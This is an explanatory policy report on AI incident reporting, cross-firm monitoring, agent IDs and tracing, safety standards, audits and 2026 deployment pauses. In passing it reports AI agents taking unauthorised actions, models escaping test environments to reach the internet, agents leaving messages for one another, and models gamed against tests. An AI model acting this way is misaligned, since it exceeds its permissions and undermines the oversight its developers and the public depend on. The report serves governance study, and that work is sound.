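Under SAFE, the company that had the incident would describe how it fixed the problem. GovAI wants someone to follow up and confirm that developers have made the changes they planned. Bommasani and colleagues propose sharing reports with agencies that have expertise and authority in the relevant field, so that a financial regulator, for example, could use its existing powers to deal with a faulty payment agent.

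A body that receives confidential incident reports can't easily order repairs without becoming the kind of authority that people are afraid to report to. But it could publish tests. The Linux Foundation suggests that SAFE could issue reusable ones, along with rules for detecting known faults. A customer could then check a product without relying on the supplier's word or knowing who reported the problem.

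### One near miss, from detection to alert

Suppose a property company uses an AI agent to save energy in its buildings. The agent is allowed to read the temperature and ventilation settings and suggest changes, but only an engineer can make them. The agent reaches the building controls through a connector, a small program from an outside supplier. On Monday night, the agent sends a command to switch off the ventilation in a laboratory. The command fails because the controller happens to be down for maintenance.

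On Tuesday morning an engineer notices the failed command. Nobody has been harmed, so none of the American or European laws requires a report, but solvent fumes could have built up in the laboratory overnight. The company disconnects the agent and saves its instructions, a record of its steps, its permissions, and the version numbers of the model and the connector. On Friday the company sends a confidential report in which it blames the model for not following its instructions.

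The next week, an analyst at the receiving body calls the engineer and learns that the supplier had recently updated the connector. The analyst searches earlier reports and finds two more agents that changed settings they should only have been able to read, one for a supermarket's freezers and one for a university's heating system. The three customers used models from three different developers, but all had installed the same update. In a test, the old connector blocks every attempt to change a setting and the new one allows them all. The supplier confirms that the update changed the default from "read only" to "full control".

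Eleven days after the failed command, the body sends an alert to the supplier's 900 customers and publishes it for anyone who downloaded the connector elsewhere. The alert has to name the connector and version for anyone to act on it, but it doesn't name the three reporters. The supplier may correct errors in the alert but cannot block it. The alert includes a test in which the customer tells the agent to change a dummy setting, and the attempt should fail.

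After a month, 700 customers have confirmed that they ran the test and made the repair. The body's staff telephone the other 200 and find that some did not know their agents used the connector. After 90 days, 30 still have not confirmed, so the body gives the workplace safety regulator their names and the alert, but none of the original reports.

If developers alone had to report, each of the three would have heard about one customer whose agent had disobeyed, and would probably have looked for the fault in its own model.

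## What can be monitored and shared across firms and countries?

Incident reports cover only problems that someone has noticed and recorded. To find other problems, an outside body could monitor how people use AI, how agents behave outside the company that runs them, and which services depend on which models. Companies already hold most of this information, but each has only part of it.

| What to monitor | Who holds the data now | What an outside body could see |
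|---|---|---|
| How people use AI | Companies that host models, and deployers, in their logs | Totals that companies publish, and downloads of public agent tools |
| How agents behave elsewhere | The websites and companies that agents contact | The agents' actions and, if agents carried identifiers, who runs them |
| Which services depend on which models | Each deployer knows its direct suppliers | The whole chain, if deployers and suppliers had to register it |

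### How people use AI

The UK AI Security Institute has studied agents across the market without access to any company's logs. Many developers publish tools for agents on public websites, in a common format called the Model Context Protocol. These tools include programs that send an email or make a payment. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) covers 177,436 such tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. A language model sorted them into tools that read data, tools that analyse it and tools that act on other systems. Fourteen experts each labelled 100 tools and agreed with 81% of the model's answers.

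Tools that act rose from about a quarter of downloads to 65% over the 16 months. General-purpose tools, such as those that control a whole web browser, made up 14% of published tools but 45% of downloads. Most tools were for software development, but finance grew quickly. The number of tool packages that could make payments rose from 46 to over 1,200 in the year to January 2026, according to UK AISI's *How are AI Agents used?*. Many of these packages were for cryptocurrency, where a mistaken transfer may be impossible to reverse.

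Public tools can give early warning of what ordinary customers will soon use. Someone published an unofficial tool for Google Calendar in December 2024, four months before Anthropic built one into its chatbot and eight months before OpenAI did. The institute worked with the Bank of England on the project, which included a trial of monitoring payment tools for Britain's financial authorities.

Stein had download figures for only about a fifth of the tool packages, and someone can install a tool without an agent ever using it. The figures also leave out tools that companies keep private or run remotely. Stein warns that they may mainly show what developers are trying out. A regulator could use them to see that payment agents were spreading, but not to find out how often those agents paid the wrong person.

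Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report also known as AI 800-4, looked for gaps in how organisations monitor AI after release. They reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. The gaps and obstacles they list include:

- There are no trusted standards for what to monitor, or how.
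- A developer often doesn't know how people use its model unless deployers tell it.
- Logs are scattered across different computer systems, which makes a fault hard to trace.
- Identifiers for agents are not yet standardised.
- The effects of open-weight models are hard to track.
- Monitoring is expensive, and companies have little reason to publish what they find.

The report collects problems from participants and papers but doesn't measure how common each one is. It also leaves out monitoring of the wider market, such as how many organisations have adopted AI. If companies still lack agreed ways to monitor a single system, combining results across companies will be even harder.

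### How would an agent carry an ID?

When an agent causes trouble on someone else's system, the victim can see what it did and the company that hosts the model can see which account was using it, but neither can easily link the actions to the account. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the Hugging Face intrusion, where the attack traffic gave Hugging Face no standard way to identify OpenAI and ask it to intervene.

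*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt et al., 2024) proposes an ID for each running copy of an AI system. The ID would be a unique string of characters with information attached, such as the system card, a record of past incidents, and links to any agents that the copy had created or that had created it. It would include the user's identity only where the stakes were high, for example if the copy controlled critical infrastructure.

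An ID for each copy of an AI agent is more useful than the name of its model. If the logs record only the name "Claude" for an intruding agent, the victim knows which company trained the model but not who gave the agent its task. Reid and colleagues also want IDs that distinguish between otherwise identical agents, along with a log of each agent's actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds that an agent's credentials should state what it may do, expire after a set time, and be impossible for the agent to pass on.

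In the simplest version, the company that runs the agent for a user would issue the ID and sign it cryptographically. The bank, shop or telephone company that the agent contacts would check the signature. The signature would also have to cover the agent's message, or another agent could copy a genuine ID and use it as its own.

Suppose an agent sends 50,000 requests in an hour to a small shop's website, and the site stops working. The shop's software has recorded the agent's ID, so the shop sends it to the ID's issuer. The issuer finds the account, stops the agent and warns the customer who started it. If the shop wants compensation, it can ask a court to make the issuer name the customer. If ten agents had sent the requests, the links between their IDs would lead back to the agent that created them.

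Investigators can sometimes trace an agent through internet addresses instead of an ID. Chan and colleagues accept that IDs might only save time in one of their examples, a series of scam calls. They also warn that a stolen or forged ID could lead to a false accusation, so an ID should not be the only evidence.

### Why might operators avoid IDs?

People who run AI agents have a reason to avoid agent IDs, because IDs make these people easier to sue. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that, other things being equal, anyone who creates or uses AI agents will prefer that others can't trace the agents' actions to them.

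An operator that honestly identifies its agent may also lose access to services that an agent successfully imitating a human customer can still use. United Airlines said in November 2026 that it would block unauthorised agents, according to Biometric Update's *Indicio*.

Services could reverse this incentive by giving agents with IDs better access. Chan and colleagues suggest that banks could require an ID for large transfers, and that other services could slow down requests from agents without one. They don't recommend a universal requirement, because IDs also have drawbacks and risks. People who run open-weight models on their own machines would need a simple way to get an ID, perhaps from an automated service like the one that issues security certificates to websites, though criminals among them could operate without one.

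Work on common rules is at an early stage. In February 2026, NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, was still asking in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* what information an agent's ID needs, whether the ID should last longer than one task, and how to issue and revoke the keys behind it. The centre received about 650 responses, and NIST was then looking for a set of baseline requirements, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. In November, the internet company Cloudflare and the identity company Tools for Humanity proposed a way to hold agents' users accountable without making every user disclose who they are, according to Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access*.

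### Can a victim trace an agent that has no ID?

Chocron and colleagues propose a way to trace an agent to the account running it without the operator's cooperation. Suppose an agent keeps sending abusive messages to a company's support desk. The company reports this to an authorised investigator, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, who puts an unusual reference code in the next reply. The agent passes the reply to its model, so the code appears in the model host's logs. The investigator then asks the likely hosts to search their logs from a narrow period for the code. The host that finds it can identify the account and warn the customer or stop the agent.

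Chocron and colleagues report near-perfect detection when the operator wasn't trying to hide. A malicious operator could filter out or reword strange codes, so the team also developed markers based on meaning, such as an unusual combination of subject and tone. Removing these markers also removes information the agent needs for its task.

The method works only while the agent is still reading new material, and only if a company hosts its model and keeps logs. It might have helped Hugging Face, where the attack lasted about two days, but OpenAI would have had to search the logs of its internal tests as well as its customers' accounts.

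### Checks on customers and monitoring at the point of use

Some researchers want computing providers to verify their customers' identities, as banks must. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews this idea in a wider study of how to govern the use of AI, not only its training. Identity checks are relatively easy for training, because the customers are large and rent many chips for a long time. They are much harder for everyday use, because a host receives huge numbers of small requests, many from other programs.

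Existing thresholds are based on training. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, but it does not count the computing used to run the model afterwards. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that would normally take 10^26 calculations of training might take only 10^24, well below the threshold, if the model makes many attempts at each problem.

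A model's host can tell which account sent a request, when it was sent and what the model answered. It can't see what an agent then did on other systems. A provider that only rents out chips usually sees less, mainly who the customer is and how much computing they use.

Ansari rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of AI and finds that 15 build on commercial technology already in use. This doesn't show that the methods would satisfy a regulator. The ratings assume a cooperative host and a user with limited skills. A dishonest host could lie about which model it was running, and a determined user could spread requests over many accounts. None of the 20 methods would be adequate against a state that ran the models itself. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, though a second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five.

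Poor customer checks can make a restriction broader than intended. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*.

### Which services depend on which models?

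Finance comes closest to having a map of dependencies, since EU financial firms already register their technology contracts. Stein notes that some regulators also monitor how much critical organisations depend on a few language models, and suggests that regulators track agent tools too.

To judge how many organisations a single failure could affect, a regulator needs to know which AI model each supplier uses, as well as who the direct suppliers are. Suppose 40 hospitals buy appointment software, 16 from company A, 14 from company B and 10 from company C. From the contracts alone, a regulator would conclude that one supplier's failure could affect at most 16 hospitals. But if A and B both built their products on the same model, one bad update to that model could affect 30. The regulator would discover this only if A and B had to disclose which model they used.

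A useful register would also record the version of the model, who hosts it, whether there is a backup, and how long each hospital could manage without the software. Suppliers would have to update the register whenever they changed models, which might happen several times a year. It would still miss some uses. Participants in NIST's workshops said organisations often don't know which AI services their staff use on personal accounts. An attacker could also use a complete register to find where to do the most damage, so the regulator would have to keep the details secret. But it could publish overall figures, such as the share of hospitals that rely on one model.

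### Monitoring without reading everyone's conversations

The strongest objection to market-wide monitoring is that it could become surveillance. Logs from AI models contain medical questions, business plans and private conversations, and IDs for agents would create another record of what people do. The company Indicio argues that whoever ran a central list of agents would see every booking a traveller's agent made. Websites could also track an agent that used the same key everywhere. Indicio has a commercial interest in this argument because it promotes its own form of digital credentials, but Chan and colleagues raise similar concerns and add that governments could force companies to reveal who was using an agent.

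For many purposes, though, an outside body needs only counts. In the example of the 200 companies whose agents sometimes paid an invoice twice, the shared body expected 1,000 double payments a month and counted 1,400. Each company could add a random number, typically about 5 up or down, before sending its monthly count. Nobody could tell whether a particular company had made five double payments or seven. Across 200 companies, the random numbers would largely cancel out. They would increase the normal variation in the total from about 32 to about 77, so an excess of 400 would still be obvious. Differential privacy is the formal version of this technique.

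Counts hide detail. Anthropic's Clio tool, for example, reports general patterns in how people use the company's models without publishing their conversations, but it can't definitively show what a user intended. Rao and colleagues cite Clio to illustrate the trade-off between privacy and detail.

Counts also wouldn't catch one person who split a harmful project among five providers, because each would add only a few requests to a large total. Alerts work better here, because a provider that bans someone for trying to build a weapon could tell other providers, which would search their own records for the same person. A technique called private set intersection lets two companies find the customers on both their lists without revealing the rest. But a mistaken ban could then follow an innocent person from one service to the next, so a human should review each match before the provider decides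 on a ban.

The method for tracing agents without IDs has a similar advantage, because the host searches its own logs and the investigator never sees other people's conversations. An official could still abuse the method by hiding a code on a political website to find out whose agents visited. Chocron and colleagues therefore propose that hosts accept only authorised requests, limit how many they accept, and keep a record for auditors. These protections depend on the host being honest and the authority respecting the limits.

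### What do rival developers tell one another?

The Frontier Model Forum was founded partly to give large developers a trusted channel for sharing safety information. In March 2025 it announced that all its members had signed an agreement to do so. According to slides from a NIST workshop in May 2026, they share information about weaknesses such as new jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to steal or tamper with a model, and dangerous capabilities such as advanced hacking. A member that hears about a jailbreak can test its own models before anyone tries it on them. The forum plays no part in mandatory incident reporting.

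US and European competition law restricts what rival firms can tell one another about prices, costs and future plans. US antitrust authorities said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust problems, and this should cover most information about jailbreaks. Sharing information about dangerous capabilities is more difficult, because a warning that an unreleased model has become much better at hacking also reveals to rivals how good the model is and perhaps when it will go on sale.

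Confidentiality further limits what companies can share. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and that promises to business customers may rule out sharing other information. According to the NIST workshop slides, a badly designed sharing scheme can also accidentally trigger a legal duty to report. A company might then keep quiet for fear that warning its rivals would prove it had discovered an incident. Companies can avoid much of this difficulty by sharing a description of a jailbreak with the customer's data removed, but investigators often need the full log.

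### Agreements between countries

In September 2026, President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. It is a political commitment, not a binding and verifiable agreement. In early November, Lizzi Lee and Simon Hedlin pointed out in the Slovenian newspaper Delo that neither government reliably gets the information it would need to send.

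The United States has no federal reporting law, and the Super Intelligence Force isn't a regulator. China's government has much more power over its companies, but it has divided responsibility for AI among several agencies, some of which lack technical expertise. Many of the country's best experts work at private institutes that can't demand access to a company's models or logs. The two countries were due to hold their next round of talks in November.

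Nuclear power has a stronger arrangement. Months after Chernobyl, governments adopted a treaty that requires members to notify countries that a nuclear accident could affect. Countries can also detect radiation that crosses their borders, so a government can't easily hide a large accident. But an AI agent's intrusion might look like any other cyberattack to the country it hits.

In November 2026, France led a declaration supported by companies as well as governments. According to Global News, its first supporters included Canada, Japan, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain, along with Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the Canadian developer Cohere. They promised to share more information and develop early warning systems for "serious cyber and AI control incidents". They also plan a public collection of risk assessments in a standard format, without sensitive details, so that people can compare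 models.

The declaration isn't binding. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he didn't object to its contents but that it would never work without regulators to follow up. The declaration's advantage over the US–China channel is that some of the companies that hold the evidence have signed it. They could begin sharing warnings without waiting for a new law, though each would still decide which incidents were serious enough to mention.

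## Who sets shared standards, and who checks them?

Large AI developers mostly set their own safety standards and judge for themselves whether they have met them. Laws in Europe and several US states require these companies to have a safety framework but let them choose the thresholds in it. Outside auditors and evaluators are beginning to check the companies' work, though often only against the companies' own rules.

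### Three companies, one risk

Cyber capability is a model's ability to find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for it, High and Critical. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets one. Anthropic's public log of changes to its policy (2026), up to May 2026, mentions thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for automated AI research, but none for cyber capability. Anthropic's 2025 policy had committed it only to investigate cyber capability.

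| | Cyber threshold | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws automatically | Strong security, and safeguards before public release or large-scale internal use |
| OpenAI, Critical | The model can exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Halt development until OpenAI has specified safeguards for this level |
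| Google DeepMind | The model helps attackers enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Protection of the model file against insiders and well-resourced criminals, and a safety case before public release |
| Anthropic | None in its log | Regular risk reports on all its deployed models |

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Suppose a new model can break into a reasonably well-protected company's network by itself. OpenAI would rate it High. Google DeepMind would first have to estimate how much severe harm attackers could do with it, which depends on the world's defences as well as the model. The two companies could therefore get identical test results and apply different safeguards without either breaking its own rules.

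They may also disagree about what counts as severe. OpenAI calls harm severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A cyberattack that cost $5 billion would exceed California's $1 billion threshold for catastrophic risk but fall well below OpenAI's, although OpenAI says its safeguards also address lesser harms. OpenAI also has a second definition, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes cyber offence as the risk of enabling large, sophisticated attacks, for instance by making them much easier for malicious people to carry out.

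A company's safeguards can also depend on its rivals'. If another public model is equally capable and less well protected, Google DeepMind may count its own release as adding little risk. OpenAI's framework allows a similar adjustment under certain conditions, and version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. The reasoning makes sense for a single release, because an attacker would use the less protected model. But if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the level of protection for all of them. Google DeepMind acknowledges the problem, writing that its security recommendations will "only be effective if the entire frontier AI field applies them".

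### From a legal duty to a test

Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance*, divide the work of making a standard into five layers. For cyber capability, they might look like this:

1. A law requires developers to assess whether a model could help with serious cyberattacks.
2. A standard states which abilities they must assess and what level is too high.
3. A test procedure fixes how long the model may work, which tools it gets and how many attempts it may make.
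4. Researchers build the practice networks and scoring software.
5. An approved body runs the test or checks the results, and issues a certificate.

The test procedure can determine whether a model passes a shared standard. Suppose a model breaks into a practice network in 10% of its attempts, and the standard treats a 50% success rate as dangerous. If the tester allows one attempt per network, the model scores 10% and passes, but with ten independent attempts it succeeds at least once on about 65% of networks (1 − 0.9^10) and fails. Companies that choose their own procedures can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model. Of the twelve company frameworks that METR compared in 2025, only seven included a commitment to draw out a model's full capabilities during tests.

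When Agarwal and Nene applied their layers to incident reporting, they found that most countries lacked a legal duty to report, common categories, standard procedures and certification. Work on fairness was much further along, and India's telecommunications standards body had already published a procedure for rating it.

### How does a standard become binding?

A standard can gain force in several ways. A legislature can require it, a regulator can treat it as evidence of compliance, or a court can use official guidance to judge whether a company took reasonable care. A customer can also demand it in a contract. The main AI standards differ widely in how much force they have.

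| Instrument | What it asks for | Force |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risk, in the Act's sense | Law, with fines |
| EU code of practice | Measurable risk levels, and outside evaluations with some exceptions | Voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act |
| European technical standards | Detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as hiring tools | Voluntary, but regulators presume that a company which follows an officially adopted standard complies with the parts of the Act it covers |
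| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | A process for identifying, measuring and managing risk | Voluntary |
| White House Accord | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Voluntary |

The EU code, published in July 2025, comes closest to a shared standard for the most advanced models. It requires each signatory to define measurable levels of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one level higher than any the model has reached. But each company decides where to set its levels. OpenAI's 2025 framework has no cyber level above Critical, so once a model reached Critical, OpenAI needed a higher level elsewhere to satisfy the code.

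The code also asks for independent outside evaluations. A signatory does not need one if its model is as safe as a model it has already assessed, or if it has looked for a qualified evaluator and not found one. The second exception is reasonable while there are few evaluators, but it also means a shortage weakens the rule.

The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed their original 2025 deadline for the EU AI Act's technical standards. Those standards would do little about cyber-capable models anyway, because they cover systems the Act classes as high-risk, and the Act regulates general-purpose models separately.

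President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026, the Associated Press reported. No court can enforce the accord, but a company that publicly broke it might lose goodwill in Washington. The accord's promise of an outside auditor is more specific than most earlier voluntary pledges, though an auditor needs a standard to check companies against.

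Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that the EU code, the state laws and the voluntary American commitments share no definitions, thresholds or reporting formats. Her paper examines OpenAI's June 2026 proposal to replace overlapping state laws with a federal framework. She warns that Congress could cancel the imperfect but working state laws before anyone had built the tests and trained the auditors that the federal system would need.

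### Buyers and insurers

Buyers can require suppliers to meet a standard without waiting for a law. OpenAI's proposal would make its requirements a condition of selling to the government. A hospital could likewise refuse to buy from suppliers without a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, which Agarwal and Nene describe as the first international management standard for AI. But that certificate covers how an organisation manages its AI, and a buyer could easily mistake it for proof that a particular model is safe.

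Insurers can reward companies that meet a standard with lower premiums, as the American nuclear operators' insurer does for better plants. Suppose a company pays $200,000 a year to insure itself against its AI agents' mistakes, and the insurer offers 20% off to companies that pass an outside audit. If the audit costs $30,000, a company that passes saves $10,000 overall. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that launched in 2025, applies this principle by combining a standard for agents with audits and insurance.

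Insurers need a record of past losses to set prices, and AI agents have a short one. Insurers also have a financial interest in preventing only the losses they would have to pay, so if a policy covers up to $10 million, the insurer has no more reason to prevent a $10 billion accident than a $10 million one. Insurance is therefore better suited to frequent, moderate losses, such as double payments, than to the disasters that company frameworks address. Some insurers now exclude AI from ordinary policies, which gives companies a reason to be careful but no guidance on how to do it.

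### What would an outside checker examine?

An audit of OpenAI's cyber rules would check whether the company had followed them. The auditor would need the test results, the advice of OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group, the leadership's decision and records of the security in place on the release date. An evaluation would instead test what the model can do. The evaluator would need the model itself, preferably without the filters that might hide its abilities.

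Illinois's Senate Bill 315 requires annual independent audits of large developers from 2027. OpenAI's federal proposal also includes an annual audit, but Khan objects that the auditor would check whether a company followed its own framework, not whether its public report was complete or its redactions were justified. She suggests that companies file a full, confidential copy of the report with a regulator, and that someone have the power to settle disputes over what they withhold from the public.

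Auditing a company against its own promises also gives it an incentive to keep them vague. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, so a developer with precise commitments takes a greater legal risk than one with vague commitments. A common minimum would remove much of this incentive.

New York is also creating a public evaluator. According to The Paypers, the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University will test advanced systems and help the state review companies' frameworks. Its $55 million in donations and capital should make it less dependent on fees from the companies it examines, though a donor with a stake in AI could raise the same concern about its independence.

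Evidence from pollution control suggests that who pays the auditor matters a great deal. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) ran a two-year experiment on audits of industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Normally the plants chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The researchers randomly chose a group of plants, assigned their auditors at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a plant that had broken the limit, and the plants then cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the payment alone contributed. A state could still copy the whole arrangement for AI by charging developers a fee and choosing their auditors itself.

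Under California's Senate Bill 813, as introduced in 2025, the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models, and certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits over injury or property damage. Private bodies could probably hire experts faster than a state agency. But if developers can choose among several certifiers, the certifiers have a reason to compete by being lenient, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis.

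### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this. Unlike an evaluator who receives a finished model a week before release, an embedded evaluator can watch training as it happens and speak to the staff. Most of the 2026 incidents happened during training or testing, so an embedded evaluator might have noticed some of them early. At OpenAI, for example, an evaluator could have asked in May why agents were leaving messages for one another.

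Neither pledge creates a legal duty. Both will be much more useful if the evaluators can publish findings that the company dislikes, and if the company can't end their contract for doing so. Evaluators could also become too close to the company they check. The US nuclear regulator keeps its own inspectors at every plant and moves them after some years, partly to prevent this.

Anthropic says that since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, has been able to request an outside review of the company's risk reports and must approve the choice of reviewer. The trust is still part of the company's structure, so this arrangement is weaker than having a public body choose the reviewer.

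### Do evaluations change what developers do?

OpenAI's Astra model is the best test so far, because it was the first to reach a Critical threshold. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI decided that Astra might have reached it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then required its strictest security for all work with Astra and began to monitor every use of the model with tools. Staff are expected to pause an activity if the monitoring flags a likely breach of an important security boundary and they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. Many Astra workloads stayed paused until they met the new requirements, while others continued.

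OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that in November the company released GPT-6 Cyber, a more specialised model with the same rating, to a small group of vetted customers.

The evaluation therefore had expensive consequences. But although the framework required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified safeguards for a Critical model, OpenAI itself wrote those safeguards, judged whether it had met them, and decided when to resume. It may have judged well, but outsiders can't easily tell, and another company could follow the same rule with much weaker safeguards. A longer halt would also have had a drawback, since OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 serious flaws in Firefox, which the browser's maker has begun to repair.

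Anthropic's record shows how much judgement interpreting evaluation results can require. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automated AI research, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. In 2024 the company found that it had completed one round of evaluations three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the risk minimal and extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. The longer interval may have been sensible, since rushed tests are worse, but an outside auditor would at least have asked whether the rule or the company needed to change.

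According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. The company has since dropped that commitment. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, finds that the framework also still relies on internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

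### Can secret tests prevent gaming?

Developers who know the questions in a test can train a model to do well on them without making it better at the real task. The obvious remedy is to keep the questions secret. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, October 2026) examined this remedy with a simulation. Six simulated developers competed for customers over 40 monthly rounds while a regulator, investors and the press reacted to their scores on 13 tests. In some runs, language models made the strategic decisions. The study measured the gap between each test score and how well the product served the customers who cared about the skill tested.

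With secret tests, the gap shrank on ten of the 13 and widened on three: legal reasoning, clinical reasoning and following instructions. It widened because the secret versions did not measure quite the same mixture of skills as the public ones. Suppose a model scores 0.5 for medical knowledge and 0.8 for general reasoning. If a public clinical test weights knowledge at 65% and reasoning at 35%, the model scores 0.605. If the secret version weights the two equally, the model scores 0.65, although it is no better at medicine.

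The simulation doesn't show how often this happens in practice. Its designers chose the weights and describe it as a way to generate hypotheses. It also leaves out developers' internal safety tests and any regulator that must approve a release, so it can't show whether evaluations restrain anyone. Its modest practical lesson is that whoever keeps a safety test secret should also check that the test still measures the intended danger.

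### Three objections to shared standards

Critics worry that a standard will freeze weak methods. Google DeepMind has published four versions of its framework since May 2024, and Anthropic published four versions of its policy between February and May 2026, but official standards often take years. Khan notes that some dangers, such as a model escaping human control, have no accepted measurement to standardise. One reply is to put the duty in law and let a technical body update the tests. But a body that can easily change its rules is also easier for the most expert companies to influence, so Khan wants public consultation and published reasons for each binding change. That would slow revisions, though much less than returning to the legislature every time.

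A second objection is that standards favour large firms. A $2 million audit would be 0.4% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 20% for one that earns $10 million. New York's law avoids much of this problem by covering only developers with revenue above $500 million. But a small company can also train a dangerous model, particularly as training becomes cheaper. Khan concludes that the effect on competition depends on where the threshold lies and who pays. If public money or a levy on large developers funded testing, the law could cover small companies without driving them out of the market.

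Finally, standards can turn into box-ticking. A company could hold every required meeting, file every form and still release a dangerous model. This is a serious objection to audits that look only at procedures, but a weaker one to tests in which an outsider tries to make the model do something dangerous, because good paperwork doesn't help the model pass. Even a failed test may not prevent a release, though. Under OpenAI's proposal, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would evaluate each model before release but could not block it, and the developer could go ahead once a deadline had passed. If the centre received more models than it could evaluate in time, some could be released without a completed evaluation. Anthropic has proposed a stricter system, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its evaluation.

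### Who checks the testers?

The four intrusions by Anthropic's models began in test environments that a contractor had built, and neither company had noticed that the models could reach the internet. A developer that hires a testing company therefore needs a way to know that the tests are safe.

Other industries use accreditation, in which an independent body inspects a laboratory's equipment, methods and staff before others rely on its results. ISO/IEC 17025 is an international standard for testing laboratories, but it wasn't written for laboratories testing AI systems that might escape the test environment. An AI version could require the testing contractor to run a harmless program before each session that tries to reach the internet from inside the test environment. If the program succeeded, the session could not begin. The developer should repeat the check, because a contractor can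 make an honest mistake about its own network.

California's Assembly Bill 1405, introduced in 2025, would address auditors' conduct more than their technical skill. It would require auditors to enrol with the state and let anyone report an auditor's misconduct. Enrolment would make it easier to find a bad auditor's other clients, but it wouldn't show that an auditor is competent.

Financial auditing has a stronger model. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) found that foreign auditors the board could inspect reported serious weaknesses in their clients' accounts more often than those whose governments blocked inspections. A similar body for AI could re-examine a sample of completed evaluations each year and rerun some of the tests.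 It would probably have to start with a small sample, because very few people have the skills to do this and many of them already work for the developers or the contractors.

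## Can deployment be slowed or stopped across firms?

A test that finds a dangerous model is of little use unless someone can delay or block its deployment. In 2026, developers nearly always decided for themselves whether to do so, and no authority could make the whole industry slow down.

### What companies held back in 2026

| Company | Period | What it held back | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
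| Anthropic | February – June | General release of Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills | Anthropic began a wider release |
| OpenAI | July – August | Two weeks of training on models meant for release, and its largest planned training run until 28 August | OpenAI met its own new security requirements |
| Anthropic | August | Outside hacking tests, and riskier training environments for several weeks | Most work resumed with new monitoring |
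| OpenAI | 20 September – 1 October | Training and internal use of its most capable models | OpenAI repaired the flaws it had found |
| OpenAI | October | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI shelved the release |
| Anthropic | November – January | The start of training for its next model, and general release of new frontier models | Anthropic will decide |

OpenAI paused training twice, and Anthropic paused in August, after their own models took unauthorised actions. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that during the September pause, the company had teams of agents try to break out of their closed environments and fixed the weaknesses they found. Reuters reported that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably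 stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in its latest delay, postponed training by at least six weeks to protect the new model from theft and improve its alignment. The delay did not follow a particular incident. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check the new one. But it notes that Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month to investors in its October share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The delay was therefore probably real, though outsiders can't judge whether Anthropic used the time well.

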